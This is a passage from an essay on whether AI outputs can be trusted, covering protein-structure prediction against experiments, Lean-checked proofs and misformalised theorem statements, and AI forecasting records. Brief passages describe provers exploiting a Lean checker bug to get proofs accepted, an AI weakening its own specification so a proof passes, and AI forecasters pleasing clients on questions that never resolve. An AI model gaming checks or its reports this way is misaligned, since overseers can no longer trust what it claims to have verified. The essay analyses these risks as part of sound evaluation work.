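In early news from that conference, the Xinhua reporters Mao and Yang (2026) write in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single chains, antibody complexes and complexes overall. Its system runs several prediction programs, then chooses among their candidate structures. The information comes from the supercomputing centre, which is part of the winning team, and includes no accuracy figures.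 A first place shows that a method beat its competitors on the same targets, but not how close its antibody models were to the measured structures, so we can't tell from this report whether the plateau has ended.

### When the measured structure is the one in error

The reference is a model fitted to experimental data, so when a prediction disagrees with it, the reference may be wrong. With cryo-EM, assessors can check this by comparing the prediction directly with the density map. Mulvaney, Kretsch and colleagues (2023) did this for the 2022 round in *CASP15 cryo-EM protein and RNA targets*. Ranking the predictions by their fit to the maps gave much the same order as CASP's usual scores, which is some reassurance that the references are sound. In some regions, though, a prediction fitted the map better than the reference did.

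They also let software adjust the leading predictions to fit the maps. This usually brought the models close to the reference, even when it had to move large parts of them. This is good evidence that predictions are useful starting points for building a structure, but weaker evidence that they were right to begin with, because the software had already used the maps to adjust them. Compared with the sharpest map (1.52 Å resolution), the unadjusted predictions sometimes had side chains in the wrong place, an error that GDT_TS can't detect.

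In the 2024 round, the cryo-EM assessor used the same kind of comparison to suggest possible corrections to three of the experimental structures. Laboratories had found minor errors in their own models this way before. Nobody had to defer to AlphaFold, because people could check both its model and the laboratory's against the map. Without the map, they would have to decide which model to believe based on reputation.

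Repeating an experiment shows how large its errors are. One CASP task in 2024 was to predict how water and ions are arranged around a piece of RNA that two independent cryo-EM studies had examined. The assessors first measured how closely the two studies agreed and treated that as the best score a prediction could be expected to reach. The predictions scored well below it. For most proteins CASP has no second measurement, and the GDT_TS figure of 90 is only a rough allowance for error.

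A prediction can differ from the experimental structure without either being wrong. Packing in a crystal can force a protein into a shape that it would not take in a cell. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suspect this happened to one protein in the 2022 round, whose molecules were packed unusually tightly in the crystal and whose best model scored just over 40. A prediction may also show a real shape that the experiment did not capture, which would lower its score.

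If a crystallography laboratory takes its starting phases from an AlphaFold model, the first density map will tend to resemble that model, and a careless researcher may leave some of AlphaFold's mistakes in the published structure. Comparing the prediction with that structure would then overstate the prediction's accuracy. The diffraction spots that crystallographers set aside help to detect such mistakes. A large mistake would usually fit those spots badly, but small ones in blurred regions of the map could go unnoticed.

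### Structures that nobody will measure

Laboratories will never measure most predicted structures. The AlphaFold database has more than 200 million of them, while the Protein Data Bank has a few hundred thousand measured structures, many of which are of the same proteins. The gap keeps widening. *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*, in The Scientist, describes the addition of almost two million predicted complexes to the database, and *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports on another large collection from a program called ESMFold2.

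Anyone who uses one of these structures relies on the blind tests. By the rule for clean records, finding no missed fold in the 54 evaluation units of 2024 would put the rate of missed folds below about 6% if the units were a random sample of proteins. But CASP can only use proteins that somebody thought worth studying and managed to purify and measure. A protein that doesn't crystallise or falls apart in solution is much less likely to become a target, so the test may be a poor guide to how well programs predict its structure. The 2026 round doesn't fix this, because its organisers looked for hard cases. Its scores will show where programs fail, but not how often they fail on an ordinary protein.

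A user also runs one program, usually with its standard settings, while many of CASP's headline figures use the best model that any group submitted for each target. In 2022, standard AlphaFold 2 matched the best result for only about two thirds of the targets. For the rest, groups improved GDT_TS by 10% or more, mostly by generating many more candidate structures and preparing the input more carefully.

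The second reason for trust is that AlphaFold estimates its own accuracy. It gives each amino acid a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which predicts how well the distances to nearby atoms will match an experiment. KataGo's estimates were also confident before it lost to the ring attack, so AlphaFold's need to be tested separately. CASP provided one such test in 2024, when the organisers gave groups about 8,000 models of each target and asked them to pick the most accurate. On the 24 single-chain targets where the choice mattered, the models picked by the best outside methods typically scored about 0.05 below the most accurate model, on a scale from 0 to 1. Those picked using AlphaFold's own estimates scored about 0.02 below it.

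Those results show that the scores can rank models, but a user also wants to know how often a prediction with a given score is right. In *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026) convert AlphaFold's scores for the surface where two proteins meet into the probability that the prediction reaches a set quality. Their method, isotonic calibration, matches each range of scores to the share of predictions in that range that turned out to be good, and ensures that a higher score never means a lower probability. If it works, about 80 of every 100 predictions with a stated probability of 80% will reach that quality.

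Researchers can fit such a conversion only to complexes with measured structures, and it may fail on types of complex that are rare among them. It also can't distinguish correct from incorrect predictions that have the same score.

Researchers understand fairly well how the inference fails. It can fail when a protein has few known relatives, because AlphaFold works largely by comparing a protein's sequence with similar sequences from other organisms. This comparison helps because amino acids that touch tend to change together over evolution. The lowest-scoring target of 2022 was an aphid protein whose only known relatives were in a specialised online collection. Long proteins are also harder to predict. In the 2024 review, only three of the 21 evaluation units where even the best model scored below 90 came from proteins shorter than 500 amino acids. A confident prediction of one shape also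 doesn't rule out the protein taking others.

pLDDT is also a local measure. A protein with two sections can score above 90 throughout while the angle between the sections is wrong, which is why AlphaFold reports a separate estimate for the relative positions of distant parts. Asking a second program is less help than it might seem, since the large majority of methods in the 2024 round used some version of AlphaFold. Their agreement on an unmeasured protein is a cross-check between close relatives, much like comparing two chess engines that learned from the same network.

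### Predictions as hypotheses

In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2024) argue that people should treat AlphaFold's predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses". They compared predictions for 102 proteins with crystallographic density maps, which they computed without using the published structures so that the maps would not favour those structures over the predictions. Many predictions matched the maps remarkably well, but the average correlation over the whole set was 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86 for the published structures. Some regions that AlphaFold predicted with very high confidence were distorted or had side chains in the wrong positions.

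Some of the mismatch between an AlphaFold prediction and a published structure may come from the crystal, which can change the protein's shape. To test this, Terwilliger and colleagues compared structures of the same protein from different kinds of crystal. These typically differed by 0.6 Å, while predictions differed from the published structures by 1.0 Å. Crystal packing may therefore explain a good part of the difference but probably not all of it.

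This seems to conflict with CASP's finding that predictions of single chains have reached the limit set by experimental error, but much of the conflict comes from measuring different things. CASP's finding concerns the backbone of the best model from all competitors, and GDT_TS gives some credit to atoms up to 8 Å from their experimental positions. Terwilliger and colleagues compared one program's predictions, including side chains, with the experimental data. Both findings can be right, and which is more useful depends on the user's purpose.

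A biologist who wants to disable a protein can often use a confident prediction to choose which amino acids to alter, because a test of the altered protein will soon show whether the choice worked. A chemist designing a drug to fit a pocket needs errors of about 1 Å or less, and the drug itself may change the pocket. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend measuring the structure in such cases, particularly when the details involve a molecule that the prediction left out.

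## Does a machine-checked proof show that the intended theorem is true?

Biologists need a laboratory to confirm a predicted protein structure, but a mathematical proof can be checked from its text alone. If each step follows from earlier ones by accepted rules, the theorem is true, whoever or whatever found the proof. Mathematicians normally check the steps by reading them, which is slow for long proofs and can be miserable for AI-written ones. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, called the first AI-written proof that his collaborator sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", according to Quanta's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. A proof checker is a program that checks the steps instead.

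### How the kernel tests a proof

Lean is the best-known proof checker. Leonardo de Moura developed its first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving that code is correct, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. A user writes a formal statement of a theorem in Lean's language, then a proof in the same language.

Lean treats a proof as an object built from smaller pieces. For instance, a proof of "if A then B" is a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The pieces depend on definitions, theorems that people have already proved and a few axioms. Users usually build proofs by giving commands called tactics, which search for suitable pieces and put them together.

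A small program called the kernel then checks the finished object. Suppose one step applies the theorem "no even number greater than 2 is prime" to a number *n*. The kernel looks for a proof that *n* is even and a proof that *n* is greater than 2, and rejects the whole object if either is missing. It applies the same check whether a student, a tactic or a swarm of AI agents wrote the step, so it catches a mistake by any of them. Similarly, a simple checker can verify an endgame table, which removes the need to trust the complicated program that built it.

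People still have to trust the kernel, the computer it runs on and the axioms. Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, and a command lists the axioms that any given theorem depends on. Reservoir's *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, the page of a project on fluid equations, reports that the command lists only the three standard axioms for its four main theorems. It also reports that none of them contains "sorry", the keyword that marks a missing proof. The list of axioms matters because an added axiom can prove anything. For example, someone who adds the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom can then prove it in one line.

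The software around the kernel can also fail. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let a tactic report success on a theorem that the kernel had never properly checked. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI system trained to write Lean proofs, depended on this bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, but a system rewarded for every accepted proof will tend to learn whatever gets proofs accepted, including exploiting other bugs.

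Few mathematicians used proof checkers while people had to write the proofs. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, estimate that a formal proof can take a person ten times as long as an informal one, and Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), says the work was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. AI systems now do most of it. In September 2026, Anthropic's full formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem "hardly caused a stir", according to Computational Complexity. Most of the remaining human work is getting the formal statement right.

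### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel certifies that a proof establishes its formal statement. It has no access to what the writer meant.

Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a customer can never overdraw an account. The balance is deposits minus withdrawals, so she writes:

```
theorem never_overdrawn (deposits withdrawals : ℕ) :
    0 ≤ deposits - withdrawals := Nat.zero_le _
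```

The symbol ℕ means that both quantities are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The part after ":=" is the proof, which cites a library theorem that no natural number is below zero. The kernel accepts the proof, even though a customer who deposits 2 and withdraws 3 has overdrawn the account.

The cause is Lean's definition of subtraction. Subtracting one natural number from another must give a natural number, so Lean's subtraction stops at zero and 2 − 3 is 0. The programmer has proved only that a natural number is not negative. If she replaces ℕ with ℤ, the integers, the theorem becomes false, and she finds that she must also assume withdrawals do not exceed deposits. The bank's software would have to enforce that condition, and she had wanted to verify that it does.

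Lean has other similar conventions. Any number divided by zero is zero, and so is the square root of −1 in the real numbers. These conventions are harmless if the statement's conditions exclude such cases.

Conditions can also contradict each other. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example from an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The problem concerns a sequence whose smallest period is *N*, and the formal statement expressed "smallest" by requiring that no number below *N* be a period. But zero is below *N*, and it always counts as a period because shifting a sequence by zero places doesn't change it. No sequence meets the condition, so the theorem is true whatever it concludes, and a prover can finish in one line by pointing out the contradiction.

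Both are examples of misformalisation, in which a formal statement differs from the informal claim it should express. Some misformalisations turn a true claim into a false one, and people usually notice these because nobody can prove them. Others make the claim easier to prove, so the statements that AI systems have proved will include a larger share of these than the full set they attempted.

### How often translations go wrong

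Ospanov and colleagues measured the effect of misformalisation, where a formal statement doesn't match the intended problem, on miniF2F, a standard set of 488 competition problems written in both English and Lean. An AI pipeline had to read each English problem, write a formal statement and prove it, and it earned credit only if the statement matched the original problem. Earlier papers had reported about 97% accuracy for the best translation system and 69% for the best prover, which suggests that together they would solve about 67%. The pipeline solved about 36%, or 49% with a newer prover.

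Ospanov and colleagues found two main reasons. First, other researchers had used language models to grade the translations, and people who know Lean gave them lower grades. Second, the provers had been scored on miniF2F's own formal statements, many of which were easier than the English problems. For one pairing of translator and prover, counting every accepted proof gave 60% on the test half of the set, while counting only proofs of the original problem gave 35%. The English and formal versions disagreed for more than half of the problems, and 16 formal statements were impossible to prove. After Ospanov and colleagues corrected over 300 formal statements, the best pipeline solved 70% of the problems.

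The automated judge checks a translation by using a language model to turn the Lean back into English and comparing the result with the original problem. When Herald, one of the translators, had a single attempt at each problem, the judge was too strict, accepting 50% of translations where people accepted 55%. When Herald had 128 attempts, the judge accepted at least one for 97.5% of problems, but people agreed for only 63%. This probably happened because more attempts gave the judge more chances to accept a bad translation. If it wrongly accepts 3% of bad translations and its mistakes are independent, it has a 98% chance of accepting at least one of 128 bad translations of the same problem.

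*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight systems translated 227 university-level statements into Lean. A translation "compiles" if Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, true or not. To pass the full test, it also had to be judged faithful by two language models from different companies. On a random sample, this test matched the majority of human reviewers 91.5% of the time, and its mistakes were mostly rejections of good translations. The paper's own system, which could revise its work using Lean's error messages, compiled 87.2% of the statements and passed the full test on 57.7%. People reviewed every rejection and confirmed about four fifths of them as real errors. Lean's feedback helped the system produce more translations that compiled, but nearly half of that gain consisted of translations that failed the test of meaning.

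Lee, Hwang and colleagues found a similar gap with *LEAN-GAP* (2026), their collection of graduate algebra exercises. They ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex on all 1,966 exercises in a textbook, and it kept retrying until Lean accepted the code.

| Study | Translator | Passed the automatic check | Judged faithful | Judge of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ospanov and colleagues | Herald, 128 attempts | 97.5% (language-model judge) | 62.7% | People |
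| Ospanov and colleagues | Kimina, 128 attempts | 98.4% (language-model judge) | 90.6% | People |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tool-using agent | 87.2% (compiles) | 57.7% | Two language models |
| Lee and colleagues | Codex with retries | 95.5% (at least part compiles) | 51.2% | One language model |

These rates come from different problems and different judges, so they can't be used to rank the translators. They may also be out of date for the strongest systems. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as one of two judges. It accepted 83% of translations from each of two much newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own one-attempt translations. A further review classed only 4 of the newer models' 54 rejected translations as translation errors. However, Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewing models, so it reviewed some of its own translations. The review also covered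 only rejected translations, so it would miss misreadings that the judge and translator share.

Benchmarks for testing provers also contain errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search Lean statements for known traps, such as subtraction without a condition that rules out a negative result, and ran them on 13 released versions of five benchmarks. The programs raised 4,833 warnings over about 10,000 entries. For 398 of the warnings, the programs could prove the fault mechanically, for example by finding a counterexample. Neither number is an error rate, because the versions overlap, one statement can set off several warnings, and half of the 398 are axioms in a single benchmark, ProverBench. The programs also cannot detect when a well-formed statement omits half of the original question, while language models can do so only unreliably. On a set of 92 problems with known labels,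 GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real.

Faults in a benchmark can lower scores as well as raise them. The researchers corrected 20 provably defective statements on which two provers had scored zero. One prover then solved three of them, and the other solved two.

### The easier version of an Erdős problem

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved number 124 in Lean without human help. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat server, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked people to wait until someone who knew the problem had confirmed that the formal statement was right.

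Bloom answered that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the question. But Erdős had asked two versions. The harder one appeared in a 1996 paper with three co-authors, and the easier one in two little-known problem collections the year after. Aristotle had solved the easier one, and its proof seemed to have no bearing on the harder one. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Mindplex quotes in *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, noted that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result called Brown's criterion. Under this criterion, if a list of whole numbers starts with 1 and each later number is at most one more than the sum of those before it, as in 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, then every positive whole number is a sum of different numbers from the list.

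Boris Alexeev, who ran Aristotle on the problem, had described its formal statement as a faithful version of "(a strengthening of)" the conjecture on the website. Even if he was right, the result could still be weaker than people thought, because the English wording also lacked the condition. Ammanamanchi and colleagues class the case as a misformalisation, but on Bloom's account the weak wording came from Erdős himself. Bloom wondered whether Erdős had miswritten the problem, though he called this pure speculation. Comparing the Lean with the website line by line would not have exposed the difference, which was found by someone who knew the 1996 paper.

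The proof was suspiciously short. Buzzard remarked on its length and said that most interesting problems are unlikely to have very short solutions. Provers are good at finding errors in a formal statement because they will use any route to a proof that the statement allows. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the formal statement of Erdős problem 480 required the variable *m* to be non-zero when it should have required this of *n*.

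### Navier–Stokes and the proofs that followed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Clay's official description gives four versions of this problem, labelled A to D. Proving A or B would show that smooth flows stay smooth forever, and proving C or D would show that they can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

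On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof of C and D by an unreleased system that ran about 10,000 AI agents at once. GPT-6 Astra produced a Lean version in a further 17 hours. The company posted both the paper and the code, and said it did not intend to claim the prize. Comparing the Lean statement with Clay's determines whether the code settles the problem, while comparing the Lean proof with the written paper determines whether the paper's argument is sound.

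On the first comparison, a commenter on the Computational Complexity post presumed that somebody had carefully checked the statement by then. The essay *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) found no announcement by 20 September that an outsider had compiled the code in a clean environment, audited its axioms and confirmed that its statements were Clay's C and D. The most direct outside judgement since comes from Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who thinks the Lean code accurately expresses a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

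The same article reports that Hansen's team found a mismatch in the second comparison. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), the team's paper, examines passages of OpenAI's proof, including Lemma 8.6, and finds that the Lean code often puts stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the written paper does. A lemma with stricter assumptions covers fewer cases, so proving it in Lean leaves the broader written version unproved. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem can be true while the written paper contains an error, and Lean's guarantee doesn't cover the written argument that mathematicians study to learn why fluids blow up. Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its own review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require a solution to have been in print for two years and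 to have won general acceptance.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts in 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that many of the proofs have Lean versions and that the company will add more. An advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study helped OpenAI with practices for release, revision and citation, but the article names nobody outside the company who has compared the Lean statements with the manuscripts. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* recounts that Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that a person who had proved the result related to the Riemann hypothesis would get an instant Fields Medal, mathematics' best-known prize, but his remark is about the result's importance. Readers who want to check a manuscript without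 a Lean version still have to read the proof. Later that month OpenAI also said that a model had proved part of the Millennium problem on Yang–Mills theory, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists examined it, so outsiders cannot check it.

The clearest example of outside review concerns another Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians have known since 1859 that the spread of the prime numbers depends on the inputs for which a formula, the Riemann zeta function, equals zero. The hypothesis is that all these inputs, apart from a known set of trivial ones, have a real part of one half. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had found with Claude. The next day the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its main library, certified "both the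 statement and the proof", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. No person had read the whole argument. These groups have an interest in Lean's success, but anyone can repeat their check.

On the same day as Alpöge's release, he and Buckmaster also claimed a Navier–Stokes blow-up with no outside force. Their 79-page paper depends on a numerical data file they had not yet published, so nobody outside the team could fully check it.

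### Ways to check a statement

The main defence against a misstated theorem is still for people to read the formal statement. For *LEAN-GAP*, one mathematician prepares each exercise and another compares the Lean with the English. Lee and colleagues found this the slowest and subtlest part of the project even though the material was standard, which they expected to surprise people outside the field. They had completed 430 of the 1,966 exercises. Part of the difficulty is that they were formalising statements without proofs, so they could not notice when a proof was suspiciously easy or impossible.

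Reviewers can partly check that a formal statement matches the intended theorem by proving small facts about it, often called sanity lemmas. The bank's programmer could have used Lean to compute the balance after a deposit of 2 and a withdrawal of 3. In CombiBench, an attempt to prove that the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … has a smallest period of 2 would have failed. Giving one example that meets all of a theorem's conditions shows that they don't contradict each other. Proving the theorem again with a condition removed shows that the condition is unnecessary, which may mean that somebody wrote it down wrongly. These tests catch only the errors that reviewers think to look for.

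Back-translation lets someone who doesn't read Lean help check a formal statement, but a fluent English version can hide a problem such as truncated subtraction, and Herald's results show how automated back-translation can mislead. It is safer as a way to find statements that need attention than as a way to approve them.

Another method is to have two people write the formal statement separately and then prove in Lean that the two are equivalent. The kernel can check that proof because both sides are formal. For Navier–Stokes, Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* already provides a second set of Lean statements, covering all four of Clay's versions, and explains its choices. For example, the fluid's history starts at time zero, so the time derivative there must be one-sided, using only later times. Lean's ordinary derivative is two-sided and returns zero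 where a function has no derivative. A proof that OpenAI's statements imply DeepMind's would let a reader check whichever set is easier to read.

Agreement between two formal versions of a theorem helps only if their errors are independent. Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Surface Sensitivity in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, reworded problems without changing their meaning and had models translate both wordings. In all 602 pairs where both translations compiled, the two were equivalent. The models were therefore consistent, but they could have made the same error in both translations.

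One example from Feng and colleagues is a textbook exercise: show that for *n* > 1, the whole numbers modulo *n* are not a group under multiplication. (Every element of a group needs an inverse, and zero has none.) One Lean translation meant "no group structure exists on these *n* elements", and it matched the benchmark's reference answer. The other meant "some element has no multiplicative inverse". Feng and colleagues count the first as correct and the second as too weak. But the first, as they print it, is false, because it doesn't specify multiplication and the same *n* elements do form a group under addition. The second expresses the exercise well. The first translation passed the equivalence test because it had the same error as the reference answer.

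Other tools, such as comparator from Lean's community, reduce the chance that a prover has cheated in the proof. Comparator allows only a conservative set of axioms and bars risky tactics. One of these tactics proves a claim by running compiled code, so a reader has to trust the compiler as well as the kernel, and compiler bugs have produced "proofs" of false statements. Someone still has to supply the right statement, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that comparator doesn't deal with every fault in the surrounding software.

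### How much a person still has to read

A reader who wants to know what a Lean theorem means must read its statement, every definition the statement uses, and every definition those use, down to a library they trust. They can skip the proof and any definitions used only in it, because a bad definition there can't change the statement. A reader checking a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have little to read, because Mathlib, Lean's main library, already defines the zeta function and states the hypothesis in a few lines. The few subtle points are that the formal statement must exclude the trivial zeros and the input 1, where the zeta function is undefined but Lean must assign it a value.

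A machine-checked proof saves reviewers less work when the statement needs new definitions. Buzzard's example in 2025 was another Millennium problem, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which claims that two quantities attached to an elliptic curve are equal. Mathlib defined elliptic curves but neither quantity. Anyone formalising the conjecture would first have to define both, and reviewers would have to read those definitions as closely as they would read a proof. In this case they could at least compare the Lean definitions with textbooks that specialists agree on.

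Software often has no textbook statement against which to check a formal theorem. To prove a program correct, engineers must write a specification, a formal statement of what the program should do. When researchers verified seL4, the small core of an operating system, they had to revise the specification many times before it matched the behaviour they intended. Such a proof also assumes a model of the machine. Most of these models leave out Rowhammer, a hardware flaw in which repeatedly reading some memory cells can change neighbouring ones, so the theorem doesn't apply to a chip with that flaw.

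For AI systems, proving a theorem may be easier than stating the right one. Researchers can state exactly, and sometimes prove, that changing each pixel of a certain image by less than a set amount won't change a network's label for it. That rules out one kind of failure on one image. "The system recognises every bus" has no formal statement, because the task is fuzzy. "The system will not help anyone cause serious harm" would need definitions of helping, harm and seriousness, along with a model of the people who use the system. These definitions would all be new, and competent readers would disagree about them.

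Formal methods suit narrower claims, such as that a program running an AI agent never sends data to an address outside an approved list. Engineers should still write the specification themselves before an AI system tries to prove that the program meets it. If the system writes the program, the specification and the proof, it can make the task easier by weakening the specification, and the proof checker will accept the result. A reviewer can check one line about an approved list, but reviewing thousands of lines of unfamiliar definitions written by the same system could take as much expert judgement as reading the program.

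## Does a record of good forecasts justify trust on questions that never resolve?

A proof checker can settle a theorem as soon as its statement is written correctly. A forecast needs the same care with wording, and then people have to wait. Nobody can score an answer to "Will the economy do badly next year?", because people will disagree about what counts as badly, but anyone will be able to look up the answer to "Will the statistics office report that the economy shrank in 2027?" Forecasters call a question resolved once its answer is known.

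AI systems now predict events a few months away about as well as strong human forecasters. People also ask them about events decades away and about the effects of policies that no government has adopted. The systems' records cover only questions that have resolved, so a good record alone doesn't justify trusting their answers to these other questions.

### The Brier score and calibration

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

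This rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely and says so expects to score 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Exaggerating to 100% or hedging to 60% would worsen the expected score to 0.20. In general, saying *q* when the true probability is *p* adds (*q* − *p*)² to the expected score.

A forecaster is calibrated if the events she rates at 80% happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. If another forecaster says 90% on a quarter of mornings and 10% on the rest, and is just as well calibrated, she scores 0.09 because her forecasts separate the wet days from the dry ones.

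Luck matters as much in a forecasting record as in a short chess match. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a blog post by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, estimates that it takes around 100 separate questions to distinguish skill from lucky guesses. The project ran forecasting tournaments and called its most accurate participants "superforecasters". They have been the standard for comparison since.

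### Where AI forecasters stand

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI systems on new questions as they resolve. Half the questions come from data series such as interest rates and share prices, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference between the best systems and superforecasters. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which had been the superforecasters' strongest area.

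The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions once, in July 2024. AI systems have since answered different questions, and the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that two-year-old forecasts by people working largely alone poorly represent superforecasters, who normally discuss and update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

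It is also unclear what the market questions measure, because forecasters see the market's price when they answer. An analyst writing as Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and that none clearly beat it after a correction for running 527 tests. This comparison is slightly harsh, because it uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, while the entrants saw one ten days older. But 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying the older price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters scored about 5.7 and 4.7 points better than copying it would have, on a 100-point scale.

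Live tournaments allow a more direct comparison. In early 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus put ten professional forecasters against the best bots on 99 questions and hid the professionals' answers from the bots. The bots' combined forecasts lost by 1.25 points per question, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. A year earlier they had lost by 20 points. But nine of the ten professionals individually finished above every bot.

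An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to everyone, on 5 September, and other AI systems came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winner's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, but the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and the contest covers only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose writer works with an AI forecasting company, calls such wins closer to "exhibition results" than to strict head-to-head tests. The evidence supports rough equality on questions a few months out, but not yet a clear AI lead.

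### Back-tests and leaked answers

Waiting for questions to resolve takes months, so developers often test a system on past questions instead. They restrict it to information from before a certain date, ask it to predict what happened next and score it immediately. If any hint of the outcome gets past the restriction, the system looks better than it is.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes how search engines can leak hints about a question's outcome. In one example, a search limited to earlier dates still returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College, which was relevant only because of what happened at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Such results can help a system by showing which details turned out to matter, even if they don't contain the answer.

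The choice of questions can also reveal outcomes. Someone writing back-test questions today about 2025 will probably draw on news from 2025. If a company shut down in 2024, that news will hardly mention it, so the back-test will contain few questions about its 2025 results. A forecaster working in 2024 could reasonably have been asked many such questions. A question about a company in the back-test therefore suggests that the company survived.

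Small leaks can matter because the margins are small. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI had matched superforecasters, describes a back-tested system that scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111. Its developers estimated that leaks affected 1.65% of search results. If each forecast drew on ten results and the leaks fell at random, about 15% of the questions would have included at least one. A system with a true score of 0.111 would reach 0.108 by learning the answers to 3% of the questions. According to the review, leakage or noise could still explain the claims of parity made up to then. The later results from ForecastBench and Metaculus are stronger evidence, since nobody knew the outcomes when the systems answered.

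Start-ups also replay past questions to improve their systems, according to Hindustan Times. If those replays contain leaks, developers may choose the version that is best at exploiting them.

### From resolved questions to unresolved ones

The usual argument for trust is that a forecaster who scored well on resolved questions will give a good probability on the next one. This works if the new question resembles the old ones in the respects that affect accuracy, including subject, distance in time and what the forecaster gains from being right.

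Good forecasting records have been a poor guide to accuracy on AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems that year. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September. Events that well-calibrated forecasters give a 5% chance happen about one time in twenty, so a single miss is weak evidence against them, but forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. Some experts suggest treating these misses as one large shared error, because AI capabilities tend to advance together. Others suspect that the method that usually wins, starting from historical rates and adjusting slightly, fails in this field. On either view, a forecaster's success with elections and oil prices does not show that its forecasts about AI are sound.

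A question without a market also gives forecasters no price to start from. Dominus compared ForecastBench's own simple models with and without the market price in their instructions. Without it they scored 51.5, while always answering 50% scores 50. With it they scored 68.1, still below the 70.9 they would have scored by repeating it. The leading systems do much more research than these simple models, but their published scores don't show how well they would do without a market to consult.

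Incentives also change when a question won't resolve. The forecaster no longer loses points for being wrong, and may gain more from sounding wise or agreeing with the client. The company that sells an AI forecaster has fees to protect, and the client chooses the instructions. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that an AI forecaster instructed to assume that AI will advance quickly gives higher estimates on all AI-related questions without really working out the implications. If nobody can score the answers, the person who wrote the instruction may not notice the problem.

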